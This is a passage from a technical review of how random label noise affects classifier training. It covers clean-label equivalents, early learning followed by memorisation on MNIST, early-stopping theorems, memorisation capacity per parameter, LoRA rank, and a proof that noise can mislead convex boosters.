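| 8 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 52 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.031 | 75 | 170 |
| 50 | 0.882 | 0.0016 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.00043 | 5,400 | 11,000 |

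The fourth column gives a lower bound on the average number of noisy labels any method needs to identify a group's class with certainty. Voting needs a little over twice that number to be about 90% reliable, so a better way of combining the labels could reduce the number needed by only a modest factor.

The two MNIST datasets that gave 90% accuracy contained almost the same amount of label information. The 22,000 examples at α = 10 contained as much as about 290 clean labels, and the 510,000 at α = 50 contained as much as about 365.

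The same dilution ratio does less harm when there are more classes, because the random labels are spread over more of them. At α = 5, an MNIST label carries about 4% of the information in a clean label, and an ImageNet label about 10%. At that ratio, 83% of the ImageNet labels are wrong, but the correct label is still about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. The 70% result on ImageNet is impressive for other reasons, but α = 5 is a milder test there than on MNIST.

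### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, directly measured how many noisy labels are worth one clean label. They fine-tuned a pre-trained text model with about 395 million parameters to choose between named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. They replaced some of these labels with wrong options chosen uniformly at random and tested on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. They also trained a simple classifier on word and character counts from the same data.

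They then estimated that, for the text model at 20% noise, 1,098 clean examples would give the same accuracy as the noisy set. Interpolating between points on their clean learning curves gives the other clean-data equivalents in the table.

| Labels replaced | Text model's accuracy | Equivalent clean examples | Simple classifier's accuracy | Equivalent clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9% | 2,818 | 85.9% | 2,818 |
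| 20% | 83.5% | 1,098 (39%) | 79.1% | about 1,100 (39%) |
| 40% | 78.1% | about 450 (16%) | 66.4% | about 390 (14%) |

At 40% noise, the simple classifier lost 19.5 points of accuracy and the text model lost 8.7, but each did as well as it would have with a clean dataset about 15% as large. The simple classifier seems to have lost more accuracy because it depended more on having plenty of data.

Most of the questions had 3, 5 or 12 options. Under the information formula, labels for such questions are worth 42% to 61% as much as clean labels at 20% noise, and 14% to 34% as much at 40% noise. The measured values are just below the formula's range at 20% noise and near the bottom of its range at 40%. The text-model results come from single runs, and Khan and Misri treat only the order of magnitude as reliable.

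They also repeated the 20% test on half the data, where noise lowered the text model's accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 on the full set. At 10% noise on the full set, they detected no loss, although their margin of error allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points.

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) express the two-class theory as an effective sample size, where D examples with a share ρ of flipped labels are equivalent to D(1 − 2ρ)² clean ones. In their experiments, however, they corrupted text instead of class labels. They trained small language models on up to 10 billion tokens (word pieces) and replaced half the tokens in some of the passages with random ones. They also trained translation models on sentence pairs and blanked out half the tokens in some of the pairs.

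One study modelled the part of the loss that depends on data as B/(D^β Q^γ), where D is the amount of data and Q is the share of uncorrupted samples. The fitted γ was about 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. Since classical theory suggests exponents of 1 or more, the study concluded that the models were more robust to corrupted data than the theory predicts.

That comparison mixes two different exponents, because the theory's exponent describes the effective amount of data and γ describes the loss. In their formula, the clean dataset with the same loss has size D·Q^(γ/β). With their fitted values of β, the exponent γ/β is about 1.0 for language modelling and 0.7 for translation. An exponent of 1.0 means that corrupting a passage raised the loss about as much as deleting it. That is still a much smaller effect than for flipped labels, where the exponent is 2. A passage full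 of random tokens looks abnormal, so a model can probably learn to treat it separately from ordinary text, much as Rolnick and colleagues' network was unharmed by random labels on white noise. A normal photograph with a wrong label has no abnormal appearance to help the model do this.

### Why accuracy falls before the threshold

When a dataset's size is fixed, extra data can't make up for the noise. At ρ = 0.4, the 60,000 labels of MNIST carry as much information as about 19,600 clean ones. The equivalent number of clean labels falls to about 1,160 at ρ = 0.8, 320 at ρ = 0.85 and 55 at ρ = 0.88, or five to six clean examples per digit. All of these noise levels are below the threshold of 0.9, so the correct label is still the most common one on average, but there are too few labels to show it reliably.

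Accuracy drops only slightly at low noise levels because MNIST has far more labels than a network needs to reach 90% accuracy, and noise uses up that surplus first. On a harder task, where every added example still improves accuracy, the decline starts at a lower noise level.

The measured requirement of 200 clean labels per unit of α gives a rough estimate of the highest ρ at which the convolutional network would stay above 90% accuracy. For a dataset of fixed size, this requirement means 200α(1 + α) examples in total. With 6,000 images, the network should stay above 90% up to about ρ = 0.75. The limit is about 0.85 with 60,000 images and about 0.88 with 600,000. Each tenfold increase in data raises the limit by a smaller amount as it approaches 0.9.

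Baygorrea and Gomes' best result on fixed-size MNIST at ρ = 0.8 was 86.3%, a little lower than this estimate suggests, but they used a multilayer perceptron, a type of network that tolerated noise less well in the 2017 experiments. A shortage of data can't explain their network's later fall to 20.0%, because the labels carried the same information after 200 epochs as at the best epoch.

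## How networks first learn the true classes and then memorise wrong labels

A network trained on a fixed set of noisy labels usually reaches its best accuracy on new examples within a few epochs, then loses much of that accuracy as it memorises the wrong labels. A large network can fit any labels, so this order isn't obvious in advance.

### Fitting ability does not explain generalisation

Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for random labels as for true ones. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time rose only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, an Inception network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

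A small Inception network matched every CIFAR-10 training label, whether the labels were true or random. It classified 85.75% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels, without weight decay or any alteration of the images, but scored at chance after training on random ones. The network and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the difference in test accuracy.

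Classical learning theory limits the gap between training and test error by measuring how flexible a set of models is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best model in the set can match random labels. For a network that can match all of them, neither Rademacher complexity nor the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension gives a useful limit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the same argument in reverse. If the models that training can reach formed a simple set, the gap would be small. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error would have to be high too, but networks trained on random labels reach a low training error.

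Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels and measured test error after training had converged. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily with the noise, up to 90%. These final errors do not show whether the networks learned the true classes before the wrong labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tracked this order of learning in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training labels became high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. The networks also became measurably more complex during this later stage, with a sharp rise in the share of images whose predicted class changed when the pixels were altered slightly.

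In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times for one epoch, each time from a different random starting point. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run. With random labels, the images differed much less in difficulty. If the network memorised each image separately, all the images should be about equally hard to learn, so the large differences in real data suggest that easy images share patterns with many others.

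### The time course on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes recorded the whole process on fixed-size MNIST in 2026. Their network had 784 pixel inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units each and ten class scores as outputs, for a total of 669,706 parameters, or about 11 per training image. They trained it for 200 epochs in batches of 256, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They drew each wrong label uniformly from the nine incorrect digits and repeated every noise level with ten random seeds.

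Two shares of the wrongly labelled training images were measured after each epoch: the memorised fraction, for which the network's top choice is the wrong label the image was given, and the share for which the top choice is the true class. For the remaining images, the network chooses a third class.

| Labels wrong (ρ) | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs | Epoch at 10% memorised | Epoch at 50% memorised | Epoch at 90% memorised | Memorised after 200 epochs |
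|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 109.1 | 98.5% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 98.0% |
| 0.6 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 96.2% |

All entries are averages over the ten seeds, which is why the epochs are fractions.

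In a typical run at ρ = 0.4, 24,000 of the 60,000 training images have wrong labels. Test accuracy peaks at about 96.5% near epoch 5, after about 1,200 weight updates. At that point the network predicts the true class for 95.7% of the wrongly labelled images (about 23,000), which is close to its accuracy on the unseen test images. It has memorised the wrong labels of at most 3% of these images. Its predictions match 59.1% of all training labels, just under the 60% that are correct.

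The network has memorised 10% of the wrong labels around epoch 12, half around epoch 20 and 90% around epoch 45. By epoch 200 it has memorised 98%, including the labels of most of the 23,000 images it had earlier classified correctly, and test accuracy has dropped to 65.9%. At every noise level the final test accuracy is fairly close to 1 − ρ, probably because a memorised label also affects how the network classifies similar new images.

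With more noise, accuracy peaks earlier, at epoch 3.1 for ρ = 0.8 compared with 5.6 for ρ = 0.2, but memorisation starts at almost the same time. At ρ = 0.8, accuracy peaks about seven epochs before the memorised fraction reaches 10%, so it starts to fall before much memorisation appears in the network's top choices. Many wrongly labelled images also go through an intermediate stage, in which the network gives them a class that is neither the true one nor the one on the label. At ρ = 0.8, 36% of the wrongly labelled images were in this stage around epoch 16, and 3% were by epoch 200.

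A small memorised fraction can arise by chance, because the network's ordinary mistakes sometimes match the wrong labels. After one epoch at ρ = 0.8, the memorised fraction was 2.4%; ordinary mistakes alone would have produced about 2.1%.

None of these noisy runs reached full interpolation, which Baygorrea and Gomes defined as matching 99.9% of the training labels. Every run did when they replaced Adam with gradient descent with momentum. The noisy runs took a median of 113 to 122 epochs, compared with 18 for clean labels. But accuracy fell by about as much with either optimiser. Averaged over the four noise levels, accuracy at the final epoch was 40.3 points below its peak with Adam and 39.8 points below with momentum. On Fashion-MNIST, again with Adam, the difference was 35.7 points. So the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on fitting the last few per cent of the labels.

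These results all come from one small architecture, but *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports the same order of events in a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. That network also predicted the true class for many wrongly labelled images before it memorised their labels. The best accuracies in the table are somewhat optimistic as a practical guide, because finding the best epoch required clean test labels, which someone with only noisy data lacks.

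### Why the shared pattern comes first

Of 100 training images of the digit 3 at ρ = 0.4, on average 60 have the label 3 and about 4.4 have each of the other labels. At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so under cross-entropy each image pushes the score of its assigned label up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1.

The 60 correct labels contribute +54 to the push on the score for class 3, and the 40 wrong ones contribute −4, for a net push of +50. For a wrong class such as 8, about 4.4 labels contribute +4 and the other 95.6 contribute −9.6, for a net push of −5.6. The wrong labels mostly cancel because they pull towards nine different classes. At this stage the network responds to all images of a 3 in much the same way, so the combined update moves all 100 towards class 3, including the 40 with wrong labels.

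*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) states the general principle that a change to the network that helps many examples at once happens much faster than one that helps a single example. This is because, for a small step, the drop in the loss is proportional to the squared length of the total gradient. For m examples with gradients of equal length, the squared length of the sum is m² times that of a single gradient if they all point in the same direction, but only m times if they are at right angles to each other.

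The fast phase ends when the shared pushes balance, which in the example is when the network gives class 3 a probability of 0.6. The 60 correct labels then push its score up by 0.4 each and the 40 wrong ones push it down by 0.6 each, a total of 24 in each direction. This probability matches the softened label that minimises the expected loss. Baygorrea and Gomes's measurements roughly agree. The average probability of the network's top choice on the training images was 0.61 around epoch 6 at ρ = 0.4, where the balance point is 0.6, and 0.74 around epoch 4 at ρ = 0.2, where it is 0.8.

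At the balance point the shared gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual images are not. A 3 labelled 8 still pushes the score of class 8 up by 0.96 and the score of class 3 down by 0.6. The network can lower its loss further only by using features that distinguish this image from other 3s, such as an odd stroke or a few stray pixels. Progress is slow because these features help with few other images, but it accumulates because the image has the same wrong label in every epoch. Each image appears once per epoch at any noise level, which may be why memorisation always started around epoch 10 to 12.

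Chatterjee tested the principle on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 25% to 100% of the images. A network with one hidden layer fitted the correctly labelled images faster. At 25% and 50% noise, these images accounted for most of the drop in loss at first, but after a few steps the wrongly labelled ones accounted for most of it. At 75% there was no such change, apparently because there were so many wrongly labelled images that their gradients, though individually weak, had the larger combined effect from the start. The measurements used only 400 images and 600 of the network's weights, and Chatterjee described the statistical evidence for the first few steps as not overwhelming.

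Results for larger networks are mixed. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) estimates how many examples in a sample of 50,000 benefit from a step along one example's gradient. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, the number was around 20 while the loss was falling, but only one or two when random pixels replaced the images. With AlexNet, however, the number for random images also reached 40 at its peak, even though the gradients in the first layer were still almost at right angles to one another, so a single number for a whole network can hide differences between layers.

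Chatterjee and Zielinski got better evidence by intervening in training. If memorisation depends on gradient directions that only a few examples support, then removing those directions should prevent it. For each weight, they took the 100 gradient values in a batch and clipped the most extreme ones before averaging. When they clipped eight values at each end, a network trained on noisy MNIST still learned the true classes but largely failed to fit the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the training labels stayed below the share of labels that were correct, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. Heavy clipping sometimes made training unstable.

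Even a linear classifier, with no hidden layers, can learn the true classes first and then memorise wrong labels. Liu and colleagues proved this for inputs that form two clusters, each with a radius much larger than the distance between their centres, in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. At first all examples have similar weight in the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority sets its direction. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, their weight shrinks and that of the wrongly labelled ones grows. The many dimensions that are irrelevant to the true classes then let the classifier memorise every wrong label.

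### The early-stopping theorem

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a network can ignore all the wrong labels in its training set if training stops early enough. Their assumptions are these:

- The inputs are vectors of length 1 that fall into J tight clusters of similar size. All points in a cluster have the same true class, though a class can have several clusters.
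- Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least g apart.
- At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong, with ρ ≤ g/8. The wrong labels can follow any pattern.
- The network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and a single output. Training starts from random weights and changes only the first layer, by gradient descent on the squared error over the whole dataset.
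- The hidden layer has at least a constant times J²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴ units. Here C is the matrix of cluster centres, ‖C‖ is its largest singular value, and λ is larger when the network can more easily tell the centres apart. The radius of each cluster is at most a constant times gλ²/J².

Then, with high probability, after a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, the network's output for every input in a cluster is closest to the number that represents the true class. This holds even for the wrongly labelled training examples. The required network width depends on the number of clusters but not on the number of examples.

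The proof uses the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each training output changes when each weight changes. Each of its singular values s measures how easily the network can change one pattern of outputs. Near the starting weights, one step with step size η multiplies the error in that pattern by about 1 − ηs². Ten steps therefore remove 99.9% of that error if ηs² is 0.5, but only 1% if it is 0.001.

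Inputs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so their outputs tend to move together. A pattern that gives a whole cluster one value therefore has a large s, while a pattern that singles out one wrongly labelled example has a small s. Real data seem to have a similar structure. When Li and colleagues computed the Jacobian for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

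A second theorem, on memorisation, shows that the weights have to move at least roughly g/r from their starting values to give two inputs a distance r apart outputs that differ by g. The weights therefore have to move far to fit a wrong label surrounded by similar, correctly labelled examples.

The theorem's noise condition excludes every noisy run in the MNIST table. The theorem covers up to 25% wrong labels for two classes at −1 and 1, where g is 2, but only 2.8% for ten classes evenly spaced over the same range, where g is 2/9.

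Most of this restriction seems to come from representing the classes as points on a line. A wrong label can be up to 2 away from the right one, so a fraction ρ of wrong labels can shift a cluster's average label by up to 2ρ. Keeping the average within g/2 of the true value therefore requires ρ to be below g/4, which is twice the theorem's limit. A standard classifier has a separate score for each class, so uniform errors don't bias it towards any particular wrong class. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a four-layer convolutional network was trained on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. When training was stopped early, the network predicted the true class for nearly all the training images.

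The theorem also doesn't cover cross-entropy, small batches, deeper networks, images that are ambiguous between classes, or the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. It can't be used to find the best epoch for a real dataset, because the number of steps involves unspecified constants.

Another limitation of the theorem is that the weights stay close to their starting values, so the network hardly changes the features it computes. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) criticises this and proves a two-stage result without that restriction, for a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units and two classes. At the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class. By the time the training loss is close to zero, it has memorised a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its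 test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates.

That proof also makes demanding assumptions. Each input has one patch with a clean class signal and one patch of random noise, and the number of values in a patch must exceed a multiple of n², where n is the number of training examples. For a training set the size of MNIST, that is more than 3.6 billion values per patch. The test inputs also reuse noise patches from the training set, so the theorem partly assumes the harm from memorising them.

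Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used approximations from statistical physics to estimate how long the useful phase lasts in networks that predict a noisy number instead of a class. When the output weights started small, a network learned the relevant features in a time that did not depend on its width, and it began to overfit only after a time proportional to its width. It eventually fit all the noise and lost the features it had learned.

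## What small models cannot memorise, and what they get wrong

Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network had about 11 parameters per training image and memorised nearly all the wrong labels over 200 epochs. A much smaller model has too few parameters to do this, which should protect its accuracy. But it may also have too few to represent the true classes, which lowers accuracy even when every label is correct.

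Both effects can be large on MNIST. A plain linear classifier has a 12% test error with clean labels. At ρ = 0.4, the larger network's error is far lower than this at its best epoch, but far higher after 200 epochs. If the noise lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by only a few points, the better choice would depend on when the network's training stopped.

Random labels can also make it harder for a small model to find a good boundary that it can represent. On some datasets, a linear classifier that would be perfect if trained on clean labels does no better than guessing when a few labels are wrong, however much data it has.

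### How much storage the wrong labels need

Suppose a network can already predict the true class of every training image. To reproduce the noisy labels, it must also store which labels are wrong and which of the nine wrong classes each of them shows, because under uniform noise neither can be predicted from the image.

Whether the label is wrong costs h(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) nats per image, a quantity called the binary entropy. Which wrong class it shows costs ln 9 nats, but only for the fraction ρ of images with wrong labels. The average cost per image is therefore

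h(ρ) + ρ ln 9.

At ρ = 0.4 this is 0.673 + 0.879 = 1.552 nats, or 2.24 bits, per image. For 60,000 images that is about 134,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. Correctly labelled images account for part of this total, because the network also has to store which labels are correct.

The information needed to memorise an image's label and the information that the label carries about the true class always add up to ln 10 nats, or 3.32 bits. There is therefore more to memorise when the labels reveal less about the classes. At ρ = 0.8, memorisation takes 3.26 bits per image.

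Baygorrea and Gomes used the same entropy to measure memorisation on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure is the information that the predictions carry about the noisy labels, beyond what the true class reveals, divided by the entropy, which is the maximum possible value. On the training images, the measure rose with the memorised fraction. On test images with freshly drawn noisy labels, it stayed near zero, as expected, because a network can't predict random errors it has never seen.

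### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information small language models can store. They trained models with GPT-2's design on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability 2^(−b), someone with the model could encode that sequence in about b bits, so the model must have stored the other 704 − b.

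The total amount of information the models stored rose with the number of training sequences and then levelled off. At the plateau, models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

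Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ran a test closer to memorising wrong labels. They trained small transformers to output a single random label for each arithmetic expression. These models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the other figure. One possible reason is that each example requires only one prediction, while a 64-token sequence requires many.

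Neither study used image classifiers, so the two figures give only a rough range for the number of parameters needed to memorise fixed-size MNIST.

| Labels wrong (ρ) | Bits per image | Bits for 60,000 images | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each | Parameters needed at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 81,000 | 23,000 | 104,000 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 134,000 | 37,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.87 | 172,000 | 48,000 | 220,000 |
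| 0.8 | 3.26 | 195,000 | 54,000 | 249,000 |

Baygorrea and Gomes's network had about 670,000 parameters, well above every entry, and it memorised the labels. A linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 parameters. Morris and colleagues cite older work that found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter for single-layer networks. At that rate, the linear classifier could store about 15,700 bits, which at ρ = 0.4 is enough for the labels of about 7,000 of the 60,000 images.

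A model with enough capacity to memorise random labels may still take too long to do it. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs needed to fit 99% of the labels depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted formula, roughly 12 × exp(11f) epochs, gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A model with twice the capacity it needs could therefore go through an ordinary training run without memorising much.

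This formula may not carry over to other networks. The MNIST runs that used gradient descent with momentum took about the same number of epochs to memorise the labels at every noise level. The formula predicts that memorisation should take about eleven times as long at ρ = 0.8 as at ρ = 0.2, because at 0.785 bits per parameter the labels would fill 37% of the larger network's capacity instead of 15%. Either multilayer perceptrons store more bits per parameter than Song and Ye's transformers, or the time they take to memorise labels follows a different rule.

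Learning a rule can take fewer parameters than memorising its outputs. Song and Ye also trained their models on correct answers to division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. With the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems, and random labels for them would carry about 43,000 bits. A model would need about 55,000 parameters to store that much, but slightly smaller models reached near-perfect accuracy on both training and test problems. Somewhat larger models could have memorised the answers but learned the rule first because that was faster.

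The division problems had no wrong labels, so they show only that a model too small to memorise can still learn. Fine-tuning provides the most direct evidence on whether limited capacity improves accuracy on noisy data.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

A small network usually differs from a large one in design as well as capacity. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning a pretrained model, comes closer to changing capacity alone. It freezes a d × k weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is called the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 590,000 numbers, while a rank-4 correction has 6,144.

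In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) bounds the number of labels such a correction can memorise. B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. The correction therefore has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. Steele argues that when there are more training examples than this, the correction cannot fit every assignment of labels, because it would have to satisfy more conditions than it has degrees of freedom.

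This argument is loose because a classifier only has to give the assigned class the highest score, and that inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation. The bound also covers a single weight matrix, while real models adapt many. Steele accepts that the bound is a guide to how difficult memorisation is, not a tight limit for classification.

The experiment used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics. Steele flipped 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels at random and trained adapters of rank 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 for 50 epochs. On clean labels, every rank reached more than 99% training accuracy. At the higher noise levels, the adapters of rank 2 and 4 did not fully memorise the labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close to 100% training accuracy even with 40% noise. A model that predicted the right topic every time would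 match only about 60% of the labels at 40% noise, so the high-rank adapters must have memorised most of the wrong ones.

The storage calculation gives a similar dividing line. With four classes, memorising an article's label takes h(ρ) + ρ ln 3 nats, or 1.60 bits at ρ = 0.4. The 120,000 training articles in AG News would therefore need about 193,000 bits. Steele adapted two attention matrices in each of DistilBERT's six layers, giving 18,432 trainable parameters per unit of rank.

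Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much LoRA adapters can store, using random token sequences as Morris and colleagues had. On a transformer with 2.2 million parameters, an adapter on the attention matrices stored 2.03 bits per parameter after long training. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, a similar adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter after a shorter run. Applying both figures to the AG News adapters gives these estimates.

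| Rank | Trainable numbers | Storage at 0.53 bits each | Storage at 2.03 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37,000 | 20,000 bits | 75,000 bits |
| 4 | 74,000 | 39,000 bits | 150,000 bits |
| 8 | 147,000 | 78,000 bits | 299,000 bits |
| 16 | 295,000 | 156,000 bits | 599,000 bits |
| 32 | 590,000 | 313,000 bits | 1,197,000 bits |
| 64 | 1,180,000 | 625,000 bits | 2,395,000 bits |

On either figure, ranks 2 and 4 are too small to hold 193,000 bits, and ranks 32 and 64 are large enough. That fits the training results, though the estimate leaves out the final classification layers, which would add storage and which fine-tuning normally adjusts too.

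Two adapters with the same number of trainable parameters may memorise quite different amounts of label noise, depending on where they are placed in the model. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about the same size in different parts of the 2.2-million-parameter model. Those on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, 1.5 times as many as those on the attention layers. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter.

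### Whether test accuracy follows

If limited capacity protects a model, the low-rank adapters should also do better on new articles. The evidence for this is weak. Steele reports that the best rank at 30% noise was about 8, but doesn't give test accuracy for each rank.

The closest available evidence is a table of results for pairs of adapters. Steele's method trains a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data, discards examples whose labels only the high-rank adapter has fitted, and can then retrain on the rest. At 30% noise, test accuracy across nine pairs of ranks ranged from 90.1% to 91.5%. The pair with the lowest ranks, 2 and 4, had the lowest accuracy, so if anything, very low ranks did slightly worse. A single run of ordinary cross-entropy training also scored 91.5%.

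These accuracy figures come from runs of about 10 epochs, whereas the memorisation tests ran for 50. High-rank adapters may do worse after longer training, but Steele doesn't report test accuracy for that case. Steele also doesn't compare the adapters with full fine-tuning, which would be needed to support the paper's title. The experiment provides good evidence that low rank limits memorisation, but little evidence so far that it improves accuracy.

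Steele's theory predicts only a small benefit from lowering the rank as noise increases. It describes the expected error as the sum of two parts, apart from constants:

r^(−2s) + (1 + ρ)rd/n.

The first part is the error from being unable to represent the true classes, which shrinks as the rank r grows, at a rate set by the exponent s. The second part is the error from fitting n noisy examples, which grows with r. The sum is smallest when r is proportional to (n/(d(1 + ρ)))^(1/(2s + 1)). With s between 1 and 2, which Steele considers typical, going from no noise to 40% noise lowers the best rank by only 6% to 11%. If the best rank was 8 on clean data, it would be a little over 7 on the noisy data.

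The two-adapter method provides some evidence that an adapter's rank affects how much it memorises. With ranks 4 and 16 and 30% noise on AG News, about 91% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, and it found about 91% of the wrong labels. So the low-rank adapter had fitted far fewer wrong labels than the high-rank one. But this may reflect how fast the adapters memorise as much as how much they can store. Steele observed that higher ranks began memorising earlier and that detection worked best around the time memorisation began. If low-rank adapters are simply slower to memorise, stopping a high-rank adapter early would give much the same protection.

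### How random labels can mislead a linear classifier

Small models can also choose a worse decision boundary for a reason unrelated to memorisation. Even below the noise threshold, training with cross-entropy is guaranteed to find the best predictions only if the model can output the softened probabilities for every input. A restricted model may be able to draw the right boundary but not produce the right probabilities on either side of it. Minimising the loss on noisy labels may then lead it to a worse boundary.

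Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this with three distinct points. Boosters are algorithms that build a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Here the vote is a linear classifier that scores each point (x₁, x₂) as F = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and predicts class +1 if F is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training chooses the weights a₁ and a₂ to minimise the average of φ(yF), where y is the label, +1 or −1.

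The function φ must be smooth, convex and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero, and it must approach zero as yF grows. Two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−yF)), meets these conditions, and so does the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm.

The dataset has four examples, all with the true label +1:

- (1, 0), the "large margin" example.
- (γ, −γ), which appears twice. Long and Servedio call these the "penalizers".
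- (γ, 5γ), the "puller".

Here γ is a small positive number. The weights a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 give every point a positive score, so a perfect linear classifier exists. Each label is then flipped with probability ρ. The theorem is that for every such φ and every ρ between 0 and 1/2, there is a value of γ below 1/6 for which the classifier with the lowest expected loss gets both copies of (γ, −γ) wrong and has an accuracy of 50%.

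For example, suppose the loss is cross-entropy, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. Since 90% of each point's labels are +1, the ideal score for every point is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9.

The weights (110, 0) would give the three examples near the origin this score, but would also give (1, 0) a score of 110. Each flipped copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of 110. Since a tenth of the labels at (1, 0) are flipped, the average loss there would be 11, far more than a lower loss at the other points could offset.

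To avoid this, a₁ must stay fairly close to 2.2. At that value, a₁ adds only about 0.04 to the scores of the points near the origin, so the main way to raise their scores is through a₂. Increasing a₂ by 1 raises the score of (γ, 5γ) by 5γ and lowers the score of each copy of the penalizer (γ, −γ) by only γ. This lowers the total loss, even after the penalizers' scores become negative.

The average loss reaches its minimum of 0.561 at about a₁ = 2.45 and a₂ = 9.27. With these weights, the point (1, 0) has a score of 2.45 and the puller has a score of 0.98, but both penalizers have a score of −0.14 and are misclassified. Any weights that classify all four examples correctly have an average loss of at least 0.574.

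With clean labels, the large score of (1, 0) would not raise the loss. Training could keep increasing a₁ until every point had a high positive score, and the loss would approach zero.

More noise makes the failure possible for a wider range of datasets. With cross-entropy, the best classifier gets the penalizers wrong when γ is below about 0.0085 at 1% noise, 0.057 at 10% and 0.083 at 40%. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact expected loss.

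Early stopping, which protects large networks from memorising wrong labels, doesn't reliably help here either. Long and Servedio rotated the four points so that the booster's first step takes it straight to the bad minimum. They also proved that boosters that cap the total size of the weights can fail. That second result is weaker evidence about noise, because the scores in their example are so small that the capped booster would learn the same wrong boundary from clean labels.

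Long and Servedio also tested a larger version of the problem, with 4,000 examples, 21 features that each take the value +1 or −1, and 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote of all the features gives the true class of every example, so it would disagree with only about 10% of the training labels. The boosters could have learned this vote, but after 100 rounds AdaBoost had an average training error of 33%, LogitBoost 30% and MadaBoost 27%.

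These datasets are designed so that noise misleads linear classifiers, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. The four-point version is also unusually easy to fix. All its true labels are +1, so adding a constant to the score, as most linear classifiers do, would solve it. A constant of 2.2 with both weights at zero gives every point the ideal score. A constant wouldn't help in the larger experiment, where the positive and negative examples are mirror images of each other.

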